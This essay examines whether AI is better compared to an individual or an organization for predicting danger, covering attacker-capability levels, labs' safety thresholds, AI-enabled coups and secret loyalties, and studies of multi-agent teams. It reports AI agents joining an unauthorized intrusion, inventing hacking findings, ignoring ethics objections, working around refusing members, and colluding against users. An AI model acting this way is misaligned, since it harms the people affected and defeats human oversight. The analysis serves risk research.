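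Yudkowsky's main reply to the analogy is a list of differences between corporations and a "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical superintelligence that would turn everything within reach into paperclips. One difference he lists is that this AI would want to kill everyone who opposed it, but people disagree about whether a powerful AI would want that, so he is assuming part of what he needs to prove. The other differences mostly concern abilities and circumstances, so we can check whether they also apply to an organization made of AI copies and to AI in 2026.

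A company can do more work at once than any employee, but it can't think faster than its employees do. Miles considers this a big part of why companies are controllable, since they react so slowly that even governments can sometimes keep up. Adding copies of an AI doesn't make it think faster either, but each copy could be much faster than a person. If a regulator took six months to respond to a harmful practice, an AI organization that worked 50 times as fast as a human one could do 25 years' worth of work in that time. Today's models already write text and code much faster than people, though they still have to wait for experiments, deliveries and human approvals. Slowness therefore provides less protection than it used to for work done on computers, but still a good deal in the physical world.

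Yudkowsky also argues that companies are no better at strategy than their best members. A company playing Go, for example, would play no better than its best player. Prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, can combine what staff know about the near future. But he knows of no similar way to combine their skill at strategy, and an outsider can often see a better plan than the one a company is following. Copies of one model have the same problem, since they share blind spots. But a developer could train one model that was a better strategist than any person and use it for every important decision.

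There is little sign that AI has reached that level in business or politics. Strategy depends heavily on judging what is worth doing, and METR's tests suggest that AI is still weaker at tasks that require judgement. For now, an AI organization probably has much the same weakness as a company, and less variety among its members.

*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* defends the analogy between AI and organizations. It argues that organizations already count as intelligent because they have preferences and a great deal of power to achieve them. An intelligence explosion, in which an intelligent system keeps making itself more intelligent, would therefore be nothing new in organizations, according to the post. Yudkowsky replies that companies can't improve the human brains that do almost all of their thinking, and that their other attempts to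 think better often just create more bureaucracy. Few even use prediction markets, perhaps because the results tend to embarrass overconfident managers.

Making more copies of an AI doesn't improve its thinking, but replacing the model with a better one improves every copy at once. A company can't upgrade 10,000 employees this way. AI already helps to develop better models, and METR estimates that it may account for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. People at Anthropic still decide what to train, and the company depends on suppliers for chips and electricity. The clearest current example of self-improvement is therefore a corporation that uses AI, so Yudkowsky's claim that corporations can't improve most of their own thinking is becoming less true of AI companies. However, as Grace points out, a feedback loop can be slow, and technology has long helped people improve technology without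 causing explosive progress.

### Staff who refuse and rivals who resist

Tobacco companies have done great harm, but Yudkowsky thinks that even their employees would object to a plan to turn everyone into paperclips. Suppose a harmful scheme needs 20 people, and each has a 10% chance of refusing to help or reporting it. If they decide independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. If 20 AI copies all react the same way, the chance remains 10%. This similarity can also help, because if a developer trained one model to refuse reliably, every copy would refuse.

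Real agents don't always act alike. About 500 of the agents in the July 2026 cybersecurity tests took no part in the intrusion at Hugging Face, but that wasn't enough to prevent it.

Human staff aren't a reliable safeguard either. *What's the Difference between the AI Threat and the Multinational Mega Corporation?* points out that states and companies have enslaved and murdered millions of people, and found enough people willing to help. One reply to that post says people have a more basic protection, because even a brutal state needs them to work and fight for it. An AI organization that could run its own power stations and factories would not need people, but none can do that today, so this protection still exists.

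Yudkowsky's last point is that companies face rivals of similar strength, including other companies, governments and the public. A superintelligence might escape this pressure by getting far ahead. In his example, a project with a two-month lead improves itself so quickly that its closest competitor can't catch up. A small lead matters much more if progress becomes extremely fast. At the pace METR measured in 2026, with time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a project two months ahead would have horizons only about 1.5 times as long as its competitor's. If horizons doubled every week, they would be about 400 times as long.

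The leading models are currently close in capability, as their nearly equal scores on the Remote Labor Index show. But competition between companies that all use the same model might provide less protection than it seems to. If copies of that model put each other's interests ahead of their users', several apparent rivals could act as one organization.

### Is there an upper limit on the danger?

These differences partly answer Grace. The case for catastrophe does need extra premises, but its supporters can supply them. AI could be faster than any human organization, improve every member at once, and need neither human staff nor human approval. Some of these premises describe AI that doesn't exist yet, so anyone who uses them to argue that today's systems could take over the world still has to show that the premises are true of those systems.

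Our experience with corporations can't put an upper limit on the danger of advanced AI, because every company and state so far has depended on people who think at human speed. We have learned little from them about what could happen without that dependence.

Some defenders of the comparison think the debate about takeover misses what makes the comparison useful. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi compare AI with markets and bureaucracies. These systems reduce a complicated world to simple summaries, such as prices or official categories. The summaries let millions of people cooperate, but they leave out details, and the systems can seem monstrous to people they harm. A language model similarly summarizes enormous amounts of text. Farrell and Shalizi argue that none of these systems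 has intentions, and that it is a mistake to see large models as future agents with their own motives.

Their comparison suggests that the people most likely to suffer are those whose situations are unusual or rare in the training data, because developers train models to perform well on average. A benefits office that relied on such a model might handle most claims well but repeatedly fail the same small group. A system doesn't need intentions to do damage. The intrusion at Hugging Face was unauthorized whether or not the agents had motives in any deeper sense.

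### What can AI law learn from corporate law?

The analogy is more useful for assigning responsibility. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, who calls AI alignment "quite similar to the central problem of corporate governance". In both cases, someone has to make sure that an agent with power to act for others serves their interests instead of its own.

Courts have long struggled to decide what a company intended, since a company has no mind. According to *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026), the legal solutions were strict liability, which doesn't require proof of intent, and the collective knowledge doctrine, which combines what different members of an organization know. Suppose one employee knows that a tank contains poison and another knows that the tank leaks. A court could then treat the company as knowing that it was leaking poison,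 even if no employee knew this. Courts could use the same approach for a team of AI agents that had each seen only part of a problem.

The law also targets individuals inside companies, because their interests differ from the company's. As Arbital explains, even if a company benefited from assassinating a rival's chief executive, the people who took the legal risk would receive only part of the benefit. The threat of prison can therefore stop a manager when a fine on the company would not. That threat can't stop an AI agent in the same way, so the law has to rely on deterring the people who build and use the agent.

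*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a startup founder who assigns three agents to research the market, develop a prototype and prepare a pitch to investors. Without further instructions, the agents might break a website's terms of service, infringe a patent or mislead the investors. They are not legal persons, and it may be hard to hold the founder responsible for what they did on their own. New laws in California and New York cover the most serious cases, in which an AI does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. These laws define the harm by comparing AI with an individual, even if a thousand agents cause it together.

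In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Yonathan Arbel and colleagues propose that AI agents operate through corporate-style legal bodies called A-corps, which a court could dissolve and whose assets it could confiscate. They argue that misaligned agents would seek resources even without a legal way to get them, and would do so less visibly. But the threat of confiscation would deter only an AI that valued its A-corp's assets and couldn't hide others elsewhere.

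In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List also treats companies and AI as similar kinds of agents. In his account, an agent has goals and beliefs about the world, and acts on both. Companies and states qualify because we can't explain their behaviour well without assuming that they have goals, and some AI systems could qualify for the same reason. If such a system does harm that no person intended or could reasonably have prevented, there may be nobody to hold responsible. List therefore argues that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it can reason and act morally, or if someone has agreed to accept liability for it.

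A published reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, argues that the demand for moral AI is too strict, because meeting it is technically difficult and regulators have other ways to check an AI's quality. It also argues that transferring liability can plausibly fill the gap only where there are independent reasons to hold a group responsible. For example, a company could sign an agreement to pay for whatever its agents did, but that alone wouldn't explain why the company deserved the blame.

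## Which comparison better predicts strategic danger?

People who want to prevent large-scale harm from AI have to decide which abilities to watch for. Their choice depends on whether they picture a dangerous AI as a brilliant individual or as a hostile organization. Security analysts mostly picture organizations. AI companies use both comparisons, sometimes in the same capability threshold.

### How security analysts rank attackers

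*Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the US research organization RAND, examines who could steal a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. It sorts attackers into five levels of "operational capacity" (OC), according to roughly how many people and how much time and money they can put into one operation.

| Level | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical attacker | Methods likely to work, out of 38 |
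|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker | 0 |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker working alone | 2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal group | 13 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | Foreign intelligence agency | 18 |
| OC5 | 1,000 leading specialists | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operation by a leading state | 29 |

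The last column counts the methods that RAND's experts gave a better than 60% chance of working against an average technology company with basic security. A method "works" if it gets the attacker one useful step closer to the weights, so a count of 29 doesn't mean there are 29 ways to steal a model. The scores are rough averages of expert opinion from interviews with 32 people, who disagreed most about the two highest levels (RAND, 2024).

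The bottom two of RAND's attacker levels are individuals and the top three are mainly organizations. By this count, replacing one capable professional with a team of ten adds 11 attack methods, as many as going from 100 specialists to 1,000. But part of the first increase comes from insiders. RAND puts a disgruntled senior researcher in OC3 along with the criminal groups, and it scores each method by the attacker in the category who is best at it. One person with the right access can therefore sometimes match a criminal group.

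The levels differ in more than staff numbers. Attackers at OC4 and OC5 have legal cover, can intercept communications and use infrastructure that a state may have spent decades building. They also reuse their tools, so an extra operation costs them much less than it would cost a newcomer. Someone with $1 billion and 1,000 AI agents would therefore not automatically be an OC5 attacker.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five levels to the theft of techniques for building AI. The paper's experts thought several methods were feasible even for amateurs, such as using exposed passwords or badly configured systems, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. But a stolen training technique is of little use to a thief without the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, though the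 thief could sell it to someone who has them.

### What the companies' thresholds refer to

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks with capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took its current form in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which dates from April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation for managing its most serious risks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since begun to replace the framework, but the company was still using it to rate models in September. The table also includes two thresholds from the third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025.

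| Company | Danger | What the threshold refers to | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical or biological weapons | People or groups with basic technical training | Individual or small group |
| Anthropic | New chemical or biological weapons | A well-funded team that lacks one world-leading specialist | One person within a group |
| Anthropic | Sabotage by misaligned AI | What an AI could do with the access it has | Neither |
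| Anthropic | Automated research | All of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or twice the normal pace of AI progress | Organizational |
| OpenAI | Known biological or chemical weapons (High) | A novice with basic relevant training | Individual |
| OpenAI | Cyber operations (High and Critical) | What an AI can do without human help | Neither |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement (High) | A mid-career research engineer assisting every researcher | Individual, many times over |
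| OpenAI | AI self-improvement (Critical) | A superhuman research scientist, or five times OpenAI's 2024 pace | Both |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction | Actors with low to medium resources | Either |
| Google DeepMind | Automated AI research | Any team of AI researchers at Google | Organizational |

The thresholds for weapons mostly refer to what one person or a small team lacks, while those for AI research mostly refer to groups. Anthropic has moved its own two thresholds in opposite directions. In March 2025, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), it had one threshold for helping "moderately resourced state programs" develop weapons and another for fully automating entry-level AI research. In the current policy, the weapons threshold refers to a team that needs one more expert, and the research threshold refers to the whole research staff.

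In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the junior-researcher threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it liked. Two weeks later, it comprehensively rewrote the policy. An early warning is supposed to come while people are still in charge, so the fact that people at Anthropic were still deciding what to train does not show that the old threshold would have raised a false alarm. Anthropic concedes in the current policy that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

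### Two ways to detect self-improvement

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is the clearest case of a company using both comparisons. A model crosses it either by being a superhuman research scientist or by helping OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. In principle, the threshold therefore gives warning at least as early as either test would alone.

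In practice, the second test may come very late. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before anyone declared the threshold crossed. At five times the normal speed, that would take only seven months. The post adds that OpenAI doesn't define a generation of improvement or say how many months "several" means, and that self-improvement was the only category in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 with no outside evaluator.

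The post's remedy is to halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months. If that means two working months, or about 334 hours, it is 3.6 doublings above the 27 hours that METR reported in November 2026. On METR's trend, AI would reach that threshold about 13 months later, in December 2027. The threshold would be an individual measure used as a proxy for an organizational danger, chosen because outsiders can check it. It could cause a false alarm if AI handled long tasks well but research was still delayed by chips or experiments. It could also trigger a halt too late if thousands of agents with shorter horizons were already speeding up research.

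Anthropic's threshold for pace is a doubling instead of a fivefold increase. In its example, computing power and efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two years of such progress into one, for an 81-fold gain. AI must also plausibly account for much of the acceleration, and further acceleration must look likely. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, which would put the company close to this threshold. But METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, so even a company that measures the right thing may not know whether it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

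Counting the work that AI does gives an earlier but less reliable signal. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports OpenAI's claim that its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. If a day of an agent's work were worth as much as a researcher's, OpenAI would have four times as much research labour as its staff alone provide. Even then, its progress might not be four times as fast. Anthropic notes in its policy that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

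### Weapons programmes

Historians of weapons programmes have found that knowing the science is seldom enough to build a weapon. In 1995, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing nuclear weapons depends partly on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people acquire by doing the work and can't fully write down. If so, an AI trained on documents would lack some of what an experienced designer knows, and a state that recruited one such designer would still lack what that designer's colleagues know.

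Management has mattered at least as much. The political scientist Jacques Hymans found in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that successful nuclear weapons projects begun before 1970 took about seven years on average, while later ones took about 17, even though the relevant science had spread. He blamed leaders in states with weak institutions, who interfered with their scientists and undermined professional standards. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reached a similar conclusion about biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). The Soviet programme was enormous, but its secrecy kept teams from learning from one another. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its biological attacks failed.

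This history favours comparing AI with organizations. A threat model that treated every well-informed person as a potential weapons programme would have predicted many more weapons than anyone built. The history also suggests that AI would help some states less than their leaders hope, because a ruler who ignores human experts may ignore an AI's advice too.

One missing expert can still be decisive. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Most such specialists would presumably refuse. Suppose that a programme has $k$ independent requirements and fails unless it meets all of them. Its chance of success is then

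$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k$$

where each $p$ is the chance of meeting one requirement. A team with a 90% chance of meeting five requirements and a 5% chance of meeting the sixth, finding the specialist, succeeds 3% of the time. If an AI can do the specialist's part and raises that 5% to 90%, the team succeeds 53% of the time. The same AI does little for a disorganized group that has a 50% chance at each of the six, raising its overall chance from 1.6% to 2.8%.

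For weapons, comparing AI with an individual expert gives the earlier warning. An evaluator who waited for AI to match a whole state programme would miss a well-run team with one gap, which may need only a small part of what such a programme provides. Comparing AI with an expert also raises false alarms about novices and badly run groups, because expert advice removes only one of their many obstacles. The resulting restrictions can get in the way of legitimate biologists. But Anthropic defines the new weapons it worries about as ones that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, and a company can accept many false alarms to avoid missing one of those.

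OpenAI's threshold for novices could also be clearer about what counts as help. It compares a novice who has the model with one who has only the tools available in 2021, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. A good written answer is evidence that the AI knows what an expert knows. But a test of the AI alone can't settle whether a novice could act on that answer, because that depends on the novice's skills and equipment.

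### Cyber operations

Hacking depends much less on tacit skill with laboratory equipment, and AI already does a large part of a hacking team's work. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organizations. Claude did 80–90% of the operational work, and people made a handful of important decisions in each campaign. Claude succeeded against only a few targets and sometimes exaggerated or invented its findings. Even so, a few people had run an operation that would once have needed a team of experienced hackers.

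Models have since become much more capable. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cyber operations. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI project in which AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, and drafted fixes for them. Each could have let someone with limited access to a computer gain more control over it.

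A time horizon would have understated this danger. METR reported a time horizon of twenty-seven hours more than two months after OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical. Twenty-seven hours is about three and a half working days, which on RAND's scale is closest to the hobbyist who spends several days on an attack. The mismatch arises because agents can search for flaws in parallel. If a thousand agents can each examine a different piece of code for a day, no single agent needs to stay on task for a year.

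Even an attacker who isn't very good benefits from making many attempts. A method with a 5% chance of working against any one target has a 92% chance of working at least once against 50 targets, if the attempts are independent. AI agents may let a lone hacker make 50 serious attempts, which one person might not have time to do alone. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and AI could let smaller states and criminal groups get closer to that volume.

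RAND's scores also suggest that AI labour could turn a capable individual into something like a criminal group more easily than it could turn an intelligence agency into a top-priority state operation. The second step depends more on physical access and human intelligence, which means using people to get information, for example through bribery. Only three of the 11 methods that become likely to work between OC2 and OC3 involve either, compared with six of the 11 between OC4 and OC5. The methods added at the top include getting past guards and placing an agent inside the target as an employee. RAND's scores are from 2024, and AI may have made some of the digital methods easier at every level since then.

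For cyber operations, the organizational comparison gives the earlier warning. An evaluator who asked only whether AI could outperform the best human hacker would have seen little to worry about in 2025, when moderately skilled agents were already doing most of the work in a cyber campaign. But the organizational comparison produces false alarms if evaluators count each copy of an AI as a staff member. A thousand agents don't come with safe houses, intercepted communications or years of access to a target's suppliers. They also don't always work on what their operators intended, as the intrusion at Hugging Face showed, though that is a danger in itself.

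OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what an AI can do without comparing it to people or organizations. For instance, a model reaches the High level if it can automate a complete operation against a reasonably well-defended target. This is easier to test than whether an AI equals an intelligence agency. But the threshold doesn't indicate how many such operations a defender should expect, which depends on how many agents an attacker can run and what they cost.

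### Seizing power

A person who wants to seize power has always needed other people's help. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep paying them, and technicians have to keep broadcasters on the air. The plotters of the August 1991 coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had formal authority, as they included the defence minister and the head of the KGB. The coup still collapsed after elite units declined to storm the Russian parliament.

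*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this need for cooperation. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, analysts and administrators, a leader could replace staff who might refuse an illegal order. The report describes three ways this could happen:

- The head of a government or company could deploy AI staff that are openly loyal to that one person instead of to the law.
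- Someone who helps to build a model could give it a secret loyalty, which it would keep after other institutions, including the armed forces, had adopted it.
- A few people could keep the most advanced AI to themselves and use it to plan, develop weapons or break into networks faster than anyone could respond.

In the first two cases, the AI only has to be good enough to fill ordinary posts, with enough copies to fill most of the posts that matter. It doesn't need to be especially good at coordinating, because a ministry or an army already has procedures and a chain of command. Loyalty is separate from competence and coordination, and no comparison of abilities will reveal it. Because copies of one model tend to react alike, a single decision during training could determine how a whole ministry of them responds to an illegal order.

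The Maven system cut the staff of a targeting cell about a hundredfold, and with it the number of people who could refuse to choose a target. Pilots and gun crews still have to carry out the strike, and no government can yet replace most of its soldiers with machines. The danger will therefore depend on physical automation, which tends to be slower than office automation, and on how many human approvals the law still requires.

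For this danger, comparing AI with an exceptional individual can raise a false alarm, because a brilliant AI strategist that nobody obeys is no more able to run a country than a brilliant professor is. The comparison can also miss the threat entirely, because a government could replace much of its staff with AI that was mediocre by expert standards. Comparing AI with an organization gives an earlier and more relevant warning, provided evaluators ask how many of the people whose cooperation a ruler needs could be replaced, as well as whether AI can do the jobs. Without the first question, this comparison would also raise false alarms, such as when a tax office is automated.

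The third route is a partial exception. If a small group had exclusive use of an AI far better than anyone else's at strategy or weapons research, the AI's lead in ability could matter more than the number of staff it had replaced. Comparing the AI with individual people would reveal that lead, but people outside the group would need access to the model to make the comparison.

None of the companies' thresholds in the table measures how far AI could replace officials or soldiers. Anthropic comes closest in its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate a large research staff, a developer should be able to show that even malicious insiders could do little to cause a catastrophe with it. That would probably require controls that even the company's chief executive could not get around. But Anthropic has not committed to following these recommendations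 regardless of what its competitors do, and they apply only after AI has transformed research, while a government could automate its administration well before then.

### Is a released model already an organization?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the choice between the two comparisons matters less than it seems, because AI can quickly go from resembling an individual to resembling an organization. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds to the view that an AI would need something like a civilization to take over the world. A new person takes decades to raise and train, while a developer can copy a finished AI as often as its computers allow. They therefore describe a newly released model as already a small civilization's worth of minds. They estimate that about 200,000 copies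 of GPT-5 were running at any one time soon after its release in August 2025.

They conclude that a million copies would exist soon after AI became smart enough to take over with that many. Trends in computing support this. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the number of copies could grow from 200,000 to a million in just over eight months. The time could be shorter if a company shifted computing power from other uses, or longer if the smarter model needed much more of it. In either case, someone who tested a single copy and found it harmless would soon have to ask what a million could do.

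But the copies running at release don't all work in harmony, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, so they aren't an AI organization. A rough extrapolation from the returns that Toby Ord measured suggests that 200,000 copies working on one problem would do about 350 to 4,000 times as much as one copy. The figure could be far higher for a task that divides cleanly, such as searching code for flaws, but most of the copies might add almost nothing to a task that doesn't, such as planning a seizure of power.

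Yudkowsky and Soares put little weight on the civilization analogy because they don't expect a copy of an AI ever to be much like a person. Their deeper reason for thinking that one system could be enough is that an AI could be far more capable than any human. It could take over human computers, factories and laboratories and use them to build what it needed, without first building its own industry. If they are right, the comparison with the best individual better predicts strategic danger, because an AI that surpassed every human strategist could gain the rest of what an organization has within months.

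That argument is strongest for an AI that doesn't exist yet. Today's models still seem weak at the judgement that strategy requires. An AI trying to take over human infrastructure would also have to get past the people who run it, who can cut off power or refuse deliveries. Existing infrastructure makes the task smaller, but one system might still be unable to complete it alone.

How much the copies matter also depends on who controls them. An ordinary customer can run only as many as they can pay for, and the developer can watch for misuse. A thief who stole the weights would still need chips to run them on. The developer already has the weights, the chips and the right to decide what all the copies do. The many copies that exist at release therefore add most to the power of the company's leadership, or of a model that had escaped control inside the company's data centres.

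## Is a group of AI agents harder to oversee than a single agent?

A developer can oversee a single agent by testing the model, reading its output and retraining it if it misbehaves. But testing each agent alone may not show how a team of them will behave. A group can end up with a set of positions that none of its members holds, and experiments suggest that teams of AI agents sometimes do things that a single agent would refuse to do.

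### When majorities contradict each other

List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe a court of three judges deciding whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. All three judges accept this rule and apply it correctly.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
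|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The court has to find the defendant liable if it votes on the two premises, but not liable if it votes on the conclusion. This is the discursive dilemma, in which each member's views are consistent but the majority votes contradict each other.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. No procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements if it must work for any combination of consistent opinions, give every member equal weight, and settle every question in the same way, using only the members' opinions on that question. A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of these requirements, for example by voting only on the premises and deducing the conclusion, or by letting one member decide.

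The dilemma can become more common as groups grow. If each member independently accepts each of two premises with a probability of 60%, the majorities contradict each other about 12% of the time in a group of three and about 96% of the time in a group of 101. This happens because in a large group, each premise usually has majority support, but only about 36% of members accept both.

Identical copies of a model would mostly agree if they saw the same evidence, so they would rarely face the dilemma. But agents in a team often see different evidence, and then an overseer can't predict what the team will do just by questioning every member. The overseer also has to know which questions the team votes on and who combines the answers.

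### Twelve tasks with a temptation

Shen and colleagues tested whether agents that behave well alone also behave well in an AI consultancy or software team. They based each of the ten consultancy tasks on an enforcement action by a US federal agency, so every task offered a way to make money that a regulator had alleged was unlawful. In one task, a bank wants higher profits from consumer loans and mentions that its most profitable customers include poorer households who keep refinancing.

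Both software tasks had measurable trade-offs. One was to build a news recommender using data in which misinformation attracted more views. The other was to write a policy for treating possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

Shen and colleagues ran each consultancy task 15 times and each software task 50 times, and scored the results from 0 to 1 for business success and for ethics. AI graders scored the consultancy results, judging ethics by how well they followed Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. The software's ethics score depended on how little misinformation it recommended or how few cases of sepsis it missed.

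With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on average than single agents at business and worse at ethics. In the bank's case, Shen and colleagues report that single agents scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, compared with 0.8 and 0.35 for teams. A single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances, while one team proposed finding customers through low-income postcodes and offering them automatic refinancing.

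Refusing a task earned a very high ethics score, so single agents might have looked better only because they refused more often. But when Shen and colleagues excluded all refusals, about 78% of the gap remained. They also had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams. The teams' proposals averaged 0.38 and the single agents' averaged 0.72. Shen and colleagues asked the raters to judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, so cautious wording earned no credit. However, the raters were crowdworkers and only one person rated each proposal, so the study can't show how much raters would agree with each other.

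The transcripts suggest that dividing the work narrowed what each agent thought about. A manager agent handed out sub-tasks, and any concern it left out of them tended to disappear. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those assigned to search the web or make financial projections just did those tasks. A single agent saw the whole problem and reasoned explicitly about ethics.

Teams also failed to act on the objections their members did raise. Some agents ignored emails about ethics and left the senders out of later emails. If an agent refused to take part, the others worked around it, so its refusal was less likely to show up in the final proposal. Other agents responded to objections by adding protective language. The bank plan, for example, included paperwork to defend its targeting to regulators. In the software team, one agent devised a strategy that maximized misinformation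 and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent did so, even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

Reorganizing the teams made little difference. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, with different hierarchies, roles and rules about who could email whom. The number of agents with instructions to ignore ethics mattered most. Hierarchies slightly lowered both the business and the ethics scores.

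Changing the model made a much larger difference. The table shows how far a team scored above or below a single agent with Opus 4.1 and with its successor, Opus 4.5.

| Setting | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| News recommender | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |

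The ethics gap between teams and single agents nearly closed in two settings, but the teams' business advantage nearly disappeared too. In the third, Opus 4.5 behaved better both alone and in teams, and the gap stayed the same. Better training of single agents can therefore nearly close the gap, but it doesn't do so reliably.

The gaps between single agents and teams were about as large for Claude Sonnet 4 as for Claude Opus 4.1, while the two OpenAI models showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams. Teams of GPT-5-mini often couldn't format their emails correctly, so they were worse at business than single agents. When Shen and colleagues graded the GPT models against OpenAI's published rules instead, single agents did better in only some of the scenarios.

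The results show that a developer can't certify a team by testing its members one at a time. They can't show how often current teams misbehave in ordinary work, because all five models date from 2025 and the tasks set profit against ethics by design.

### Conformity

Agents can also influence each other without any division of labour. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave 50 copies of a model a choice between two opinions. One agent at a time saw a list of the others' opinions and then stated its own, with no memory of earlier rounds. The experiments covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, from immigration policy to cats and dogs. In almost all cases, a single formula gave the chance that an agent would choose the first opinion:

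$$P(m) = \frac{1}{2}\left\{1+\tanh[\beta(m+h)]\right\}$$

Here $m$ is the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second, $\beta$ is how strongly an agent follows the majority, and $h$ is the agent's own leaning towards the first opinion.

If $\beta$ is 2 and $h$ is 0.2, an agent chooses the first opinion 69% of the time when the others are evenly split, but only 4% of the time when they all hold the second. A large group that starts with the second opinion can keep it for a very long time, with about 94% of its members holding it, even though most would choose the first if the group were evenly split. If $h$ were 0.3, the group would drift to the first opinion.

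De Marzo and colleagues found that groups could get stuck in this way on more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% with GPT-5-mini. But agents running on Gemma returned to supporting renewable energy over fossil fuels even when nearly all of them had started out favoring fossil fuels.

A temporary minority could also change a group's opinion permanently. When 35 agents with a fixed opinion about how to define gender joined a group of 50, the group changed its view and didn't change back after the 35 left. When the topic was energy, even 225 newcomers had no lasting effect. De Marzo and colleagues report that in some cases fewer than 10% of agents would be enough to change a group's opinion.

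"Misaligned" here means only that the group ended up with an opinion it wouldn't have reached from an even split. That opinion may be harmless. The agents also saw no arguments or evidence, so they had little to base their opinions on except the majority view. Agents with real evidence might conform less.

The formula also helps somewhat with oversight, because De Marzo and colleagues estimated it by questioning one agent at a time. A developer could show a single agent a series of invented majorities and predict from its answers whether a group would get stuck. Testing one agent can therefore reveal a problem that arises only in groups, provided the test simulates the group's influence.

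### Group size

A developer who does test a group still has to decide how large it should be. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of group size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, using a simple game. In each round, two agents drawn at random from a group choose one of two words. Each agent gains 100 points if the choices match and loses 50 if they don't. Agents remember their last five rounds. Nobody told the agents to agree as a group, but they eventually did in nearly all cases.

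Flint and colleagues tested four models on 11 pairs of words. In groups of 24, playing the game sometimes strengthened a preference the agents already had, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created one where they had none. With Llama 3.1, single agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

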